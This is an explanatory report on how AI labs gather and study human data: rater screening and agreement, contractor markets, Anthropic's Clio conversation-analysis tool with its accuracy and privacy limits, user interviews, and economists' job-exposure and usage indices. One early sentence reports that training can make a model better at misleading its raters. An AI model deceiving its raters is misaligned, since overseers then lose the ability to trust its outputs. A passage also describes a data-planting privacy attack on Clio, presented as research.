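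A separate group of InstructGPT raters who hadn't taken the screening test agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened raters did. The unscreened raters may have been more accurate, shared more biases or rated easier pairs, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

An experimenter needs ground truth to tell whether raters who agree are also correct, which is why Irving and Askell included it in their criteria for a good task. Much of the work of human data teams has no ground truth. If two people prefer different stories about a wise frog, neither is mistaken, and agreement may be the best measure available. In 2019, Irving and Askell were asking about cases where one answer is right and the judge may be unable to tell. High agreement in those cases may only mean that everyone has missed the same flaw, and later experiments found that training can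 make a model better at misleading its raters.

### Careless raters and AI-written answers

Sparrow's raters began with five to ten practice tasks and saw the correct answer explained after each one. For some tasks, the researchers also included test questions whose answers should have been obvious to anyone who understood the instructions, and they discarded data from raters who got fewer than 75% right. Such questions are a good way to catch people who aren't reading, but they can't measure how well a careful rater answers questions that the researchers themselves find hard.

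Simple tests and checks of agreement between raters are weak defences against a rater who pastes the questions into a chatbot. A good chatbot will pass most simple tests, and two raters who use the same one will tend to agree, so this cheating can make the data look better. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) addresses this problem and draws on research into peer prediction, which scores people by comparing their answers with those of others.

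Raters can also depend too much on AI when the lab itself provides it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had already added to tables of emissions data. Those who liked AI more corrected fewer of its mistakes and were less accurate overall. The AI's accuracy on the first three screens did not affect how people handled the next seven. The researchers could measure this overreliance because the task had right answers, but in preference ratings it would look the same as agreement with the AI.

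*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) examines what happens when researchers use such AI-assisted labels as ground truth for testing AI. If people tend to accept the suggestions, a model could score well because it is marked partly against its own answers.

### Specialists, suppliers and AI feedback

Labs now pay for expertise that the InstructGPT screening test didn't measure. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe companies that contract with lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to grade AI answers. Anthropic's Human Data team works with clinical pharmacists, securities lawyers, physicists and philosophers, according to its job advertisement *Program Operations Manager, Human Data*. A pharmacist can spot a dangerous dose that most people would miss, so hiring specialists can improve raters' judgment as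 well as the agreement figures.

Outside suppliers do much of the recruiting. Mercor, one of the largest, has had both OpenAI and Anthropic as clients, according to a feature reposted by beSpacific. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), said in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that its network had more than five million experts, and announced an investment that valued the company at $20 billion. Far fewer experts are working. The Star reported in *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each.

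The raters include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). A screenwriter whose account appeared on Longreads was hired and dropped by seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. An AI conducted the job interview. At OpenAI in 2022, by contrast, researchers answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. Askell had imagined a trained pool of judges, but people who lose their projects after a few weeks are hard to train or study over time.

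Hiring specialists doesn't remove the need for scalable oversight, because expertise has limits too. In 2025 a linguistics expert told The Information that he could think of three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't do, but only one or two for its successor, GPT-5. This is one person's experience in one subject, and models have improved considerably since.

Part of the screenwriter's job was to write rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer. Once an expert has written a rubric, a language model can apply it to many answers that the expert never reads. AI can also make some of the comparisons used to train a reward model. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model compares answers according to written principles. Anthropic lists knowledge of this method and RLHF as an advantage for one data operations job. Another Anthropic advertisement is for an engineer to build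 tools for developing rubrics, analysing human feedback and automatically checking the quality of rewards.

These advertisements don't show how much human feedback AI has replaced. Replacing human raters with AI also doesn't solve the earlier problem, because an AI judge trained on people's ratings may have learned their shared biases, and copies of the same judge will mostly agree with one another.

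### Whom the labs hire for this work

Most of the jobs advertised for human data teams are in operations or engineering. The advertisements don't suggest that these teams are the labs' main employers of behavioural scientists, even though the work resembles behavioural science.

OpenAI's *Program Manager, Human Data* role is typical. The program manager writes instructions, trains raters to apply them consistently and works with suppliers. These tasks could suit a psychologist, but OpenAI advertised for someone who enjoys operational work and ideally has a year or two of relevant experience, with no mention of behavioural training. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Human Data Campaigns* role involves designing data collection and measuring its quality, and the required skills are the programming languages SQL and Python.

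The job closest to behavioural science research is OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Human Data*. Its duties include studying raters and users, measuring how well methods of collecting feedback work, and running experiments to improve them. But in the advertisement, OpenAI looks for experience with machine learning software. Another advertisement with the same job title lists a background in psychology, cognitive science or human-computer interaction as a bonus. The team also had an older position, *Research Scientist, Human-AI Interaction*, from when GPT-4 was a flagship model. Its title suggests more interest in behaviour.

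Anthropic has advertised similar jobs. *Data Operations Manager, Human Data* (2026), posted in July, is a job building and expanding data operations for several research teams. *Product Management, Human Data Platform* is a job on a team that builds software for collecting data, including the screens that suppliers use.

This evidence is weak because most of the advertisements are undated and a psychologist could be doing any of these jobs. DeepMind's Sparrow paper credits five people with designing and running the data collection experiments, but two of them also built the model, so even its list of contributions doesn't separate behavioural researchers from engineers.

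OpenAI does advertise for people trained in behavioural research, but for its human resources department. It wants a *People Research Scientist* with deep expertise in research design, measurement and experiments, who would study how the company manages its own employees. For a related post on fairness and bias in AI, it lists quantitative psychology and behavioural science among the suitable degrees.

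## Anthropic's Societal Impacts team and its analysis of user conversations

Anthropic's small Societal Impacts team studies what customers use the company's chatbot for and how it affects them. Labs can't learn this from ratings of which answers people prefer. The team's main tool, Clio, sorts users' conversations by subject without researchers having to read them.

Deep Ganguli started the team alone, when Anthropic was a research lab with no product. According to his web page, he has a doctorate in computational neuroscience and was the first research director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), a profile of the team for The Verge, reported that Jack Clark, formerly OpenAI's policy director, had recruited him to help ensure that AI "interacts positively with people".

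Esin Durmus joined the Societal Impacts team in February 2023, a month before Anthropic launched Claude. Her interests included computer science, linguistics and how people sway each other's opinions online. Alex Tamkin was the third member by the time the team worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, on letting the public help set a chatbot's rules. Saffron Huang, who co-founded that nonprofit, joined in 2024. Before joining, Kunal Handa was a graduate student studying how babies learn concepts. He got in touch by sending Tamkin an unsolicited email. In December 2025, the team had nine people, in a company of more than 2,000.

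Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts*, online in April 2024, helps explain this mix. Anthropic wanted people who had run experiments on machine learning systems and had a background in data science or another technical field. One possible project was to study how using an AI system changes people's behaviour, but Anthropic didn't ask for experience in research on people. Ganguli also recruited Handa and Huang when both were considering graduate places at MIT. He argued that they could do the same research at Anthropic, with help from engineers and designers.

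Tamkin had moved from Societal Impacts to Anthropic's alignment team by December 2025. In March 2026 Anthropic merged Societal Impacts, Economic Research and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do, into the Anthropic Institute, a new research group led by Clark. The company described the institute's staff as machine learning engineers, economists and social scientists. The first hires included Matt Botvinick, a former DeepMind research director who would lead work on AI and the rule of law, and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI.

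Anthropic lists four research areas for the Institute: jobs and the economy, threats to society, how AI systems behave in real-world use, and the use of AI to develop AI. The last area includes how people can stay involved when AI systems improve themselves, which is fairly close to the concerns of the 2019 call. But none of the four is about how accurately people judge what an AI tells them.

Anthropic now says on the team's page that the team studies how Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another. The team also turns its findings into new tests and changes to Claude. The page doesn't list the team's current size.

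### From tests to real conversations

Before Claude's launch, the team could only test models and try to predict how people would use them. For example, its researchers tried to get models to produce harmful output, and Durmus compared the opinions in a model's answers with those of people in different countries. After the launch, thousands and later millions of people began using Claude for purposes the team knew little about.

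Tests before release cover only the problems someone anticipated. They also usually evaluate one conversation at a time, so they can miss problems that show up only across many. A single request for search keywords is harmless, but hundreds of accounts asking for keywords on the same topic may belong to a spam operation.

Anthropic had users' conversations with Claude, but there were far too many for staff to read, and reading them would have invaded users' privacy and exposed staff to distressing material. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described a system in which Claude reads the conversations and researchers see only a summary of each large group of similar ones. They compared it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

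The Clio paper cites Irving and Askell's 2019 paper to support using social science methods to discover behaviour nobody had predicted. This is a loose reading of the 2019 paper, which called for controlled experiments in which the experimenter could mark people's answers right or wrong. Clio observes users, and most of what it measures has no right or wrong answer.

### How Clio sorts a conversation

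Tamkin and colleagues illustrated the process with WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats. In one of them, someone asked for a social media caption for a short video on why local businesses should use video marketing. Clio handles such a request in seven steps:

1. A small, cheap model answers fixed questions, called facets, about the conversation. Asked what the user wants, it writes that they want a caption for a video about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses. Other facets include the language and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how concerning the conversation is. The model has instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
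2. A second model turns this summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. An algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into k groups, or clusters. It starts with k centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats this until the clusters settle.
4. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
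5. A larger model reads 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a title and a two-sentence description, again without private details. The caption request falls under "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".
6. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.
7. Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. The captions cluster goes under social media content, which goes under digital marketing.

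Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 at 2024 prices. Anthropic doesn't publish the values of k it uses, because knowing them would help people who abuse Claude work out how much they could do before showing up as a separate cluster.

The top-level clusters can be very broad. A question about metaphysics and a request for help with an overloaded graphics processor both fell under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". The lower levels are more detailed and can contain thousands of clusters.

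### What the accuracy figures cover

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage by hand. They compared 200 conversations with Claude's summaries and found 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests. They also reviewed 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster didn't clearly belong there.

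To test the whole process, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known subjects, covering 20 broad categories and spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. It fell to 84% on a second set about subjects such as making illegal drugs, partly because Claude was evasive and partly because some categories overlapped.

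The correct category for each conversation in this test was known, but Claude both wrote and sorted the conversations, and a conversation written to fit one category is probably easier to sort than a real one. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that about 10% of real Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Clio puts each of these conversations in a single cluster.

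A more serious limit is that the published figures are for sorting conversations by topic, and researchers now use the tool for harder questions. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design studies with Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, the nonprofit that Barnes founded, and each studied about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic (2026) reported that the Stanford group found people giving Claude consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations it studied. Claude decided which tasks were consequential, and the 2024 tests don't show how well it makes that kind of judgement.

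Anthropic warns in the appendix that Claude will answer a question even when the conversation contains no answer. For example, if asked about each user's attitude to running, Claude might conclude that someone who wants a book recommendation prefers sitting down. If asked what went wrong in a conversation, it will find something wrong in nearly all of them. The descriptions can also make minor problems sound serious, such as by calling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Clio's instructions encourage this by stating a slight preference for clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading clusters.

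Anthropic's researchers normally deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could practise only on WildChat, where they were able to read the chats and check the answers. Some questions that worked there failed on conversations with Claude, whose users do less casual and creative writing.

Clio uses an AI to judge what people have written, the reverse of the debates and rating tasks described earlier, and its privacy rules stop researchers from checking those judgements one by one. METR partly got round this problem when it wanted Claude to estimate how long coding tasks would have taken without AI. It first compared Claude's estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. The work is still in progress, but it applies to a model the kind of check against known answers that the 2019 paper recommended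 for people.

### How well Clio protects privacy

Tamkin and colleagues used 5,000 real conversations to test whether summarizing and clustering removed private information. About 10% of the conversations contained information that could identify a person or small group. That fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and the researchers found none in the final cluster descriptions. To check for this information, they used another prompted model, which had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, many with invented private details added.

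Anthropic also hired a team at Imperial College London to examine the results of the 2026 studies before publication. The team had two weeks to try to identify users and identified none. It did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with real ones from WildChat. An outsider who planted conversations in the data could sometimes get a particular user's medical details into the cluster descriptions, and automated privacy checks missed major leaks.

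Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but considers such an attack extremely difficult in practice. The attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when researchers would sample or what they would ask, and those conversations would have to be picked in a random sample of a huge amount of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have those details. Their findings are compatible with the Imperial audit, which provides little evidence about this kind of attack because the auditors worked from finished results and didn't tamper with the data beforehand.

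### Why rare uses disappear

After the audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster. This should improve privacy but will also hide more of what people do.

Suppose Clio drops any cluster with fewer than 50 conversations, and researchers take a sample of one million. If one conversation in 25,000 is about a particular dangerous activity, there would be 4,000 of them among 100 million conversations, but only 40 in the sample. If those 40 form their own cluster, Clio drops it. If they instead end up in a related cluster of 1,000 conversations, the model that writes the description reads 50 randomly chosen summaries, of which about two will mention the activity. It is instructed to write a title that reflects most of the summaries, so the activity won't appear there either.

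A larger sample would help, but the minimum number of accounts would still hide anything that only a few people do, even if they do it very often. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but serious behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and warned that it can't prove that something isn't happening.

### What people were doing with Claude

The first large study covered one million conversations from a week in October 2024, all from individual users with free or Pro accounts. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10%. Writing, research and education were also common. Smaller clusters included interpreting dreams, running games of Dungeons & Dragons and modelling traffic.

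The researchers also compared conversations by language and found that ageing populations and elderly care came up unusually often in Japanese and Chinese. When they ran Clio on public collections of chats, the results differed greatly from those for Anthropic's own users. WildChat had many requests to write prompts for an image generator, and another collection had many attempts to test a model's limits. Researchers who have only public data may therefore be misled about how people use a commercial chatbot.

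The 2024 study also left out business customers. Anthropic did not publish an analysis of how businesses use Claude through its programming interface until September 2025. Clio became the basis for the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude for work.

### How Clio entered safety monitoring

Anthropic's safety staff use Clio with some of the privacy protections turned off. They don't apply the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and they can trace results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised employees have access.

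Clio revealed coordinated activity that tests of single conversations miss. One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. They also removed a network of accounts that used identical complex prompts for sexual role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Staff review suspicious clusters before acting, and Tamkin and colleagues said Anthropic didn't ban anyone automatically because of a cluster alone.

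Expecting surprises, Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and again before the US elections of November 2024. For the elections, Claude first selected conversations with any connection to US politics or voting, and staff then reviewed clusters of them. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning that Anthropic's rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

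The third use was to look for mistakes in the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. The researchers had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often the classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details. The classifiers had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

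For this comparison, the researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct. Those ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on 200 conversations, which is good but leaves room for error. When Claude and a classifier disagree, one of them is probably wrong, and someone has to check which one.

Miles McCain, who built Clio, told Field that it became an important part of Anthropic's safety monitoring after the paper came out. The team's research therefore had a direct use in safety, because Clio helps a lab catch people who misuse a model. The research didn't follow the 2019 plan, which was meant to help people notice a model's mistakes.

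### Asking people what happens after the chat

Clio's main limit is that researchers can analyse only what people type and what Claude replies. If someone asks for help with a letter to a landlord, the conversation doesn't show whether they sent it, rewrote it or lost their flat. McCain said this left the team to guess at the actual effect on society, which made some of the most important problems hard to study.

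To ask people directly, the team used Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts interviews, which Anthropic introduced in December 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Researchers give it their aims and edit the interview plan it drafts. It then interviews each person by text for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its questions to their answers. Afterwards, researchers and Claude analyse the transcripts together.

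The first test involved 1,250 people recruited through crowdwork platforms: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. All of them had another main job. In the general group, 86% said AI saved them time, while 69% mentioned the social stigma of using it at work. One fact-checker kept quiet when a colleague said they hated AI. Clio would be unlikely to pick up this kind of experience.

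The interviews also seemed to contradict the usage data. Of the people interviewed, 65% described AI's main role as augmentation, in which it works with them on a task, and 35% as automation, in which it does the task itself. In Claude conversations, 47% of use was augmentation and 49% was automation. Anthropic suggested that people might edit Claude's work after the chat, use other companies' models too, or see themselves as more involved than they are.

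A simpler explanation may be that the first pair of figures counts people and the second counts tasks. If everyone collaborated with AI on 55% of their tasks and handed over the other 45%, they could all truthfully say that its main role was augmentation. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that people misjudge their own habits.

Crowdworkers are probably more comfortable with online tools than most people, and these were mainly in Western countries. They also knew that an AI was asking them about AI, which may have made some of them more polite about it. The team did a similar study of Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic, they reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive, though these gains are self-reported and the employees work for the company that makes Claude.

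### 80,508 interviews and a survey

The next study, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, was far larger. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude.ai users to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The most common hope, at 19%, was to do better work by leaving routine tasks to AI. Some people first talked about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what it would be for, they said they wanted more time with their families. 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they hoped for.

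Claude classified the answers and rated 67% of the people interviewed as positive about AI overall. The margin of error would be about a third of a percentage point for a random sample of users, but these people chose to take part, which could have skewed the result by much more. If users were evenly divided, and those who like AI were twice as likely to accept an invitation to talk about it, then with either 80 or 80,000 interviews, about two thirds of the people interviewed would be positive.

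The researchers acknowledged that they had interviewed active users who already found Claude worth using. The interviewer also asked about people's hopes before asking about developments that would go against them. This order could have encouraged people to describe AI as a trade-off, which was one of the study's main findings. The researchers replied that the link between a hope and the matching fear was much stronger for some subjects than others, which the order of questions alone wouldn't explain. This is a reasonable defence of the trade-off finding, but it doesn't address the question of who agreed to be interviewed.

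One result is closer to the 2019 question about judges. In 37% of the interviews, people brought up AI's unreliability as a problem, and most of them had experienced it themselves. One researcher described a series of answers that were consistent, confident and subtly wrong. But people can report only the mistakes they noticed. Someone who still believed a wrong answer would tell the interviewer that AI had been helpful. Measuring how often that happens would require tasks with known answers, which neither Clio nor the interviews provide.

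Open-ended interviews can also leave out basic facts. When Anthropic reused these interviews to study fears about jobs, it could work out the career stage of only about half the respondents.

Anthropic has since changed some of its methods. For a later study of people's work, it invites a small random sample of users each month so that the first people to respond aren't just those who use Claude most, though people can still decline. Anthropic also tells participants that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. This could help settle questions like the one about augmentation, because the interviews and the usage data would come from the same people.

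None of this research covers people who don't use Claude, so Anthropic commissioned a survey from the polling company YouGov, which questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. YouGov set quotas within each state and weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender, education and race. The respondents came from an online panel, so people who are rarely online were probably still underrepresented.

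The survey captured views that a study of users can miss. Anthropic (2026) reported that 64% of Americans worried about AI causing job losses, compared with 54% of people who used AI at work every day and 70% of people who didn't use it at all. Using AI may reassure people, or people who feel threatened by it may avoid it, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly and extend it to other countries. It published another survey, *The AI expectations gap*, in October 2026.

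## Economists measuring job exposure and real-world use

Economists at OpenAI and Anthropic study which jobs AI is likely to change. They rate the tasks in each occupation by how much AI could speed them up, then use the ratings to give the occupation an exposure score. They also analyse real conversations to find out which work tasks people use the models for. Exposure scores cover nearly every occupation but don't measure whether anyone uses AI for the work. The conversation data do show actual use, but only among one company's customers.

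### Rating tasks for exposure

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built one of the most widely used sets of exposure scores. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They started from O\*NET, a US database that breaks 1,016 occupations down into 19,265 tasks, and sorted the tasks into three groups:

- **No exposure:** a language model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
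- **Direct exposure:** a chatbot alone could at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality.
- **Indirect exposure:** a chatbot alone couldn't do this, but software built on top of it could.

Suppose an office job has ten equally important tasks. A chatbot could halve the time for two of them, such as drafting letters. For another four, such as answering questions about past orders, it would need software connecting it to the company's records. It wouldn't help with the last four, such as greeting visitors. Eloundou and colleagues calculated three exposure scores, alpha, beta and zeta, which differ only in how much weight they give to indirectly exposed tasks, meaning those that need the extra software.

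| Score | Weight of an indirectly exposed task | The ten-task job | US workers in jobs with about half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0 | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 | 3% |
| Beta | 0.5 | (2 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10 = 0.4 | 19% |
| Zeta | 1 | (2 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.6 | up to 49% |

The paper's headline figure of 19% uses beta. Beta's half weight is a rough allowance for the investment the extra software would need, and the last column shows how much the results depend on that weight.

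The score measures the share of a job's tasks that are exposed to AI, not the share of the job that AI will do. If a job with a score of 0.6 has ten tasks that take equally long, and the six exposed ones take half as long with AI, the worker saves 30% of the day. The employer could then ask for more work, cut hours or hire fewer people. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when companies would adopt the software, and their scores don't separate tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks where it replaces one. They found that occupations with higher current wages tend to be more exposed, but this doesn't predict future wages.

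The ratings are also opinions. The researchers rated many of the tasks themselves and gave others to people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI's alignment work. These raters knew the models well but mostly didn't know the occupations. GPT-4 also rated the tasks and agreed with the human ratings of direct exposure 81% of the time. Most of that agreement could be chance, because few tasks were directly exposed. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the human ones was only 0.22 for direct exposure, and 0.65 when direct and indirect exposure counted equally. Eloundou and colleagues warned against treating either set of ratings as ground truth.

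Economists can now compare exposure scores with what workers say they do. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers online. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in that person's occupation and asked which ones they regularly did, and which of those they had used AI for. Depending on the score, exposure predicted between 5% and 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. People with a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs often used it more.

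### Which tasks people bring to Claude

The first study for the Anthropic Economic Index, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), used Clio to match more than four million Claude.ai conversations with O\*NET tasks and the occupations those tasks belong to. A request to find a bug in a program counted towards software occupations, whoever sent it. Software development and writing made up nearly half of all use. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks.

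The Index also separates automation from augmentation. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little or no further input, such as asking Claude to translate a document. It also counts if the user only sends corrections, such as asking Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual. Augmentation includes learning about a subject or working on a draft with Claude. Correcting a draft is hard to distinguish from working on it together, and a model has to classify every conversation.

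In the first study, 57% of use was augmentation and 43% was automation. Augmentation made up 52% of use on Claude.ai in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. By contrast, Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of business use through its programming interface was automation.

Since the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) has sampled conversations every day instead of from a single week. The daily samples show that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Anthropic also records what each conversation produces. For work conversations, the most common product was a document or report, at 20%.

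This edition compares ordinary conversations with sessions in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude can work for long periods without help. The median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. The steady split between automation and augmentation on Claude.ai may hide a shift, since people who want to hand over whole tasks can now do so in Claude Code.

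Anthropic also linked the usage records of about 9,700 people to their answers in the monthly survey it began in April 2026. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing theirs. People who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects, and thought AI could do more of their work. Anthropic suggests that people who hand over entire tasks see directly what AI can complete, but the survey doesn't measure whether the finished work was right. People who delegated heavily also said they learned as much as other users, though Anthropic acknowledges that people can report learning while their skills decline.

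### Which messages people send to ChatGPT

OpenAI's main usage study is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. It follows ChatGPT's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The analysis covered 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

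A language model labels each message by topic, by whether it is about work, and by whether the user is asking for information, getting something done or expressing a feeling. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. In June 2025, writing accounted for 40% of work messages. In about two thirds of writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to change their own text. Only 4.2% of all messages concerned programming, as National Review noted.

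OpenAI now updates these figures in a public dataset called Signals. The October 2026 version classifies a million messages a month from adults with consumer accounts (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). Work's share of requests fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026, and writing's share fell from 34.1% to 21.4%.

Work use of ChatGPT can grow even as its share of requests shrinks. If total requests had only doubled over those 27 months, work requests would still have risen by about a quarter. The dataset also excludes Enterprise accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so work that moves to either isn't counted. Business use has been growing. From April to November 2026, requests per active business user rose 1.4-fold and requests to the most capable reasoning models rose 3.5-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says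 Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

### Why the two companies' figures don't match

Work probably makes up a larger share of Claude use than of ChatGPT use, but the two datasets can't show how much larger.

Anthropic counts conversations, while OpenAI counts messages. Suppose someone sends 13 messages about a program and then, in a new chat, one message asking for a recipe. Work makes up half of this person's use if counted by conversation, but 93% if counted by message. OpenAI's figure of 67.8% for requests unrelated to work also includes schoolwork, while Anthropic counts coursework separately from personal use. OpenAI's distinction between asking and doing also differs from Anthropic's between augmentation and automation. Someone who tells ChatGPT to write a letter is "doing", whether they send the first draft or spend an hour improving it.

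Results disagree even when researchers map chats to the same list of tasks. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and found that the correlation between any two of the four was below 0.4. They attributed much of the disagreement to classifiers usually lacking information about the user's occupation, so that they tend to assign conversations to general tasks. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written materials, a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations that together employ 2.4% of workers. For most people, editing is part of another task, such as preparing a legal document or writing up research.

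OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from US users and found that 43.5% of those about tasks specific to one occupation came from people in another. For example, a salesperson might analyse customer data instead of waiting for an analyst. An index that assigns each conversation to the occupation that normally does the task would count that salesperson as an analyst. Such an index can show which kinds of work people do with AI, but it is a poor guide to whose jobs are changing.

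### Testing finished work and modelling the economy

Usage data also don't show whether the model did the work well, which OpenAI's GDPval tests. It covers tasks from 44 occupations, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Releases List of Work Tasks It Says ChatGPT Can Already Replace*. Experts in each occupation grade the finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet. This is closer to the 2019 call than counting conversations, because a person has to judge what the model made. But the expert's opinion serves as ground truth, so a mistake the expert misses doesn't lower the model's score.

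OpenAI's economists checked whether better GDPval scores go with more use. Across 19 kinds of business department, the correlation between a new model's improvement on the test and the growth in its share of use was 0.34, Newsroom America reported. With so few departments, a correlation at least that strong would turn up about 15% of the time even if the two were unrelated. OpenAI concluded that such tests may help forecast use but don't account for everything that affects it.

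Anthropic's economists have also modelled the US economy from 2026 to 2030, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The model uses assumptions about AI's abilities to calculate growth, wages and unemployment. In it, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work. This raises productivity but displaces workers, who have to look for jobs in other occupations.

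Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes a modest scenario in which AI does 4% of tasks in the economy by 2030, GDP is 1.6% larger as a result, and unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points. In the extreme scenario, described in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026), GDP grows at more than seven times its current pace and unemployment reaches 11.9%.

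The scenarios are not forecasts: the economists gave them no probabilities, and the model leaves out business cycles and financial crises. Readers can enter their own predictions about AI in an online version and see the economic results. Much depends on how quickly companies adopt AI, which exposure scores don't measure. Korinek told NPR that AI will have no economic impact if nobody uses it, however impressive it is. He expects the next year or two to show how fast AI is spreading.

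### The economists the labs hired

OpenAI appointed Aaron Chatterji, a professor of business and public policy at Duke University, as its first chief economist in 2024. He wrote the ChatGPT study with OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming. Another co-author, Thomas Cunningham, has since gone to METR, and a third, Zoë Hitzig, has gone to Anthropic, which said she would connect its economics research to the training and development of its models. Her job is unusual because most of the economists' work only describes how people use the models.

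Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia joined Anthropic's Economic Research team in March 2026. He was already on the company's economic advisory council, according to the Richmond Fed. He is on leave from the university and leads research on how very advanced AI could change economic activity. Such an arrangement can make academic and company work hard to separate. In *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), for a Bank of England talk in June, he listed both the university and the Anthropic Institute as affiliations, but added that the views were his own and drew on research at the university.

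### Whether customers can stand for the economy

Each usage study covers only one company's customers, who may not represent workers in general. About 30% of respondents in Anthropic's linked survey had computing jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women.

Anthropic warned in its first Economic Index paper that the data covered a single platform, and OpenAI acknowledges that its consumer data probably understate business use. Anthropic argues that AI will probably have its earliest effects where it does the most work, so data on Anthropic's users can still give early warning. OpenAI has released figures for 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, and in *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) it invites researchers to match them with other economic data.

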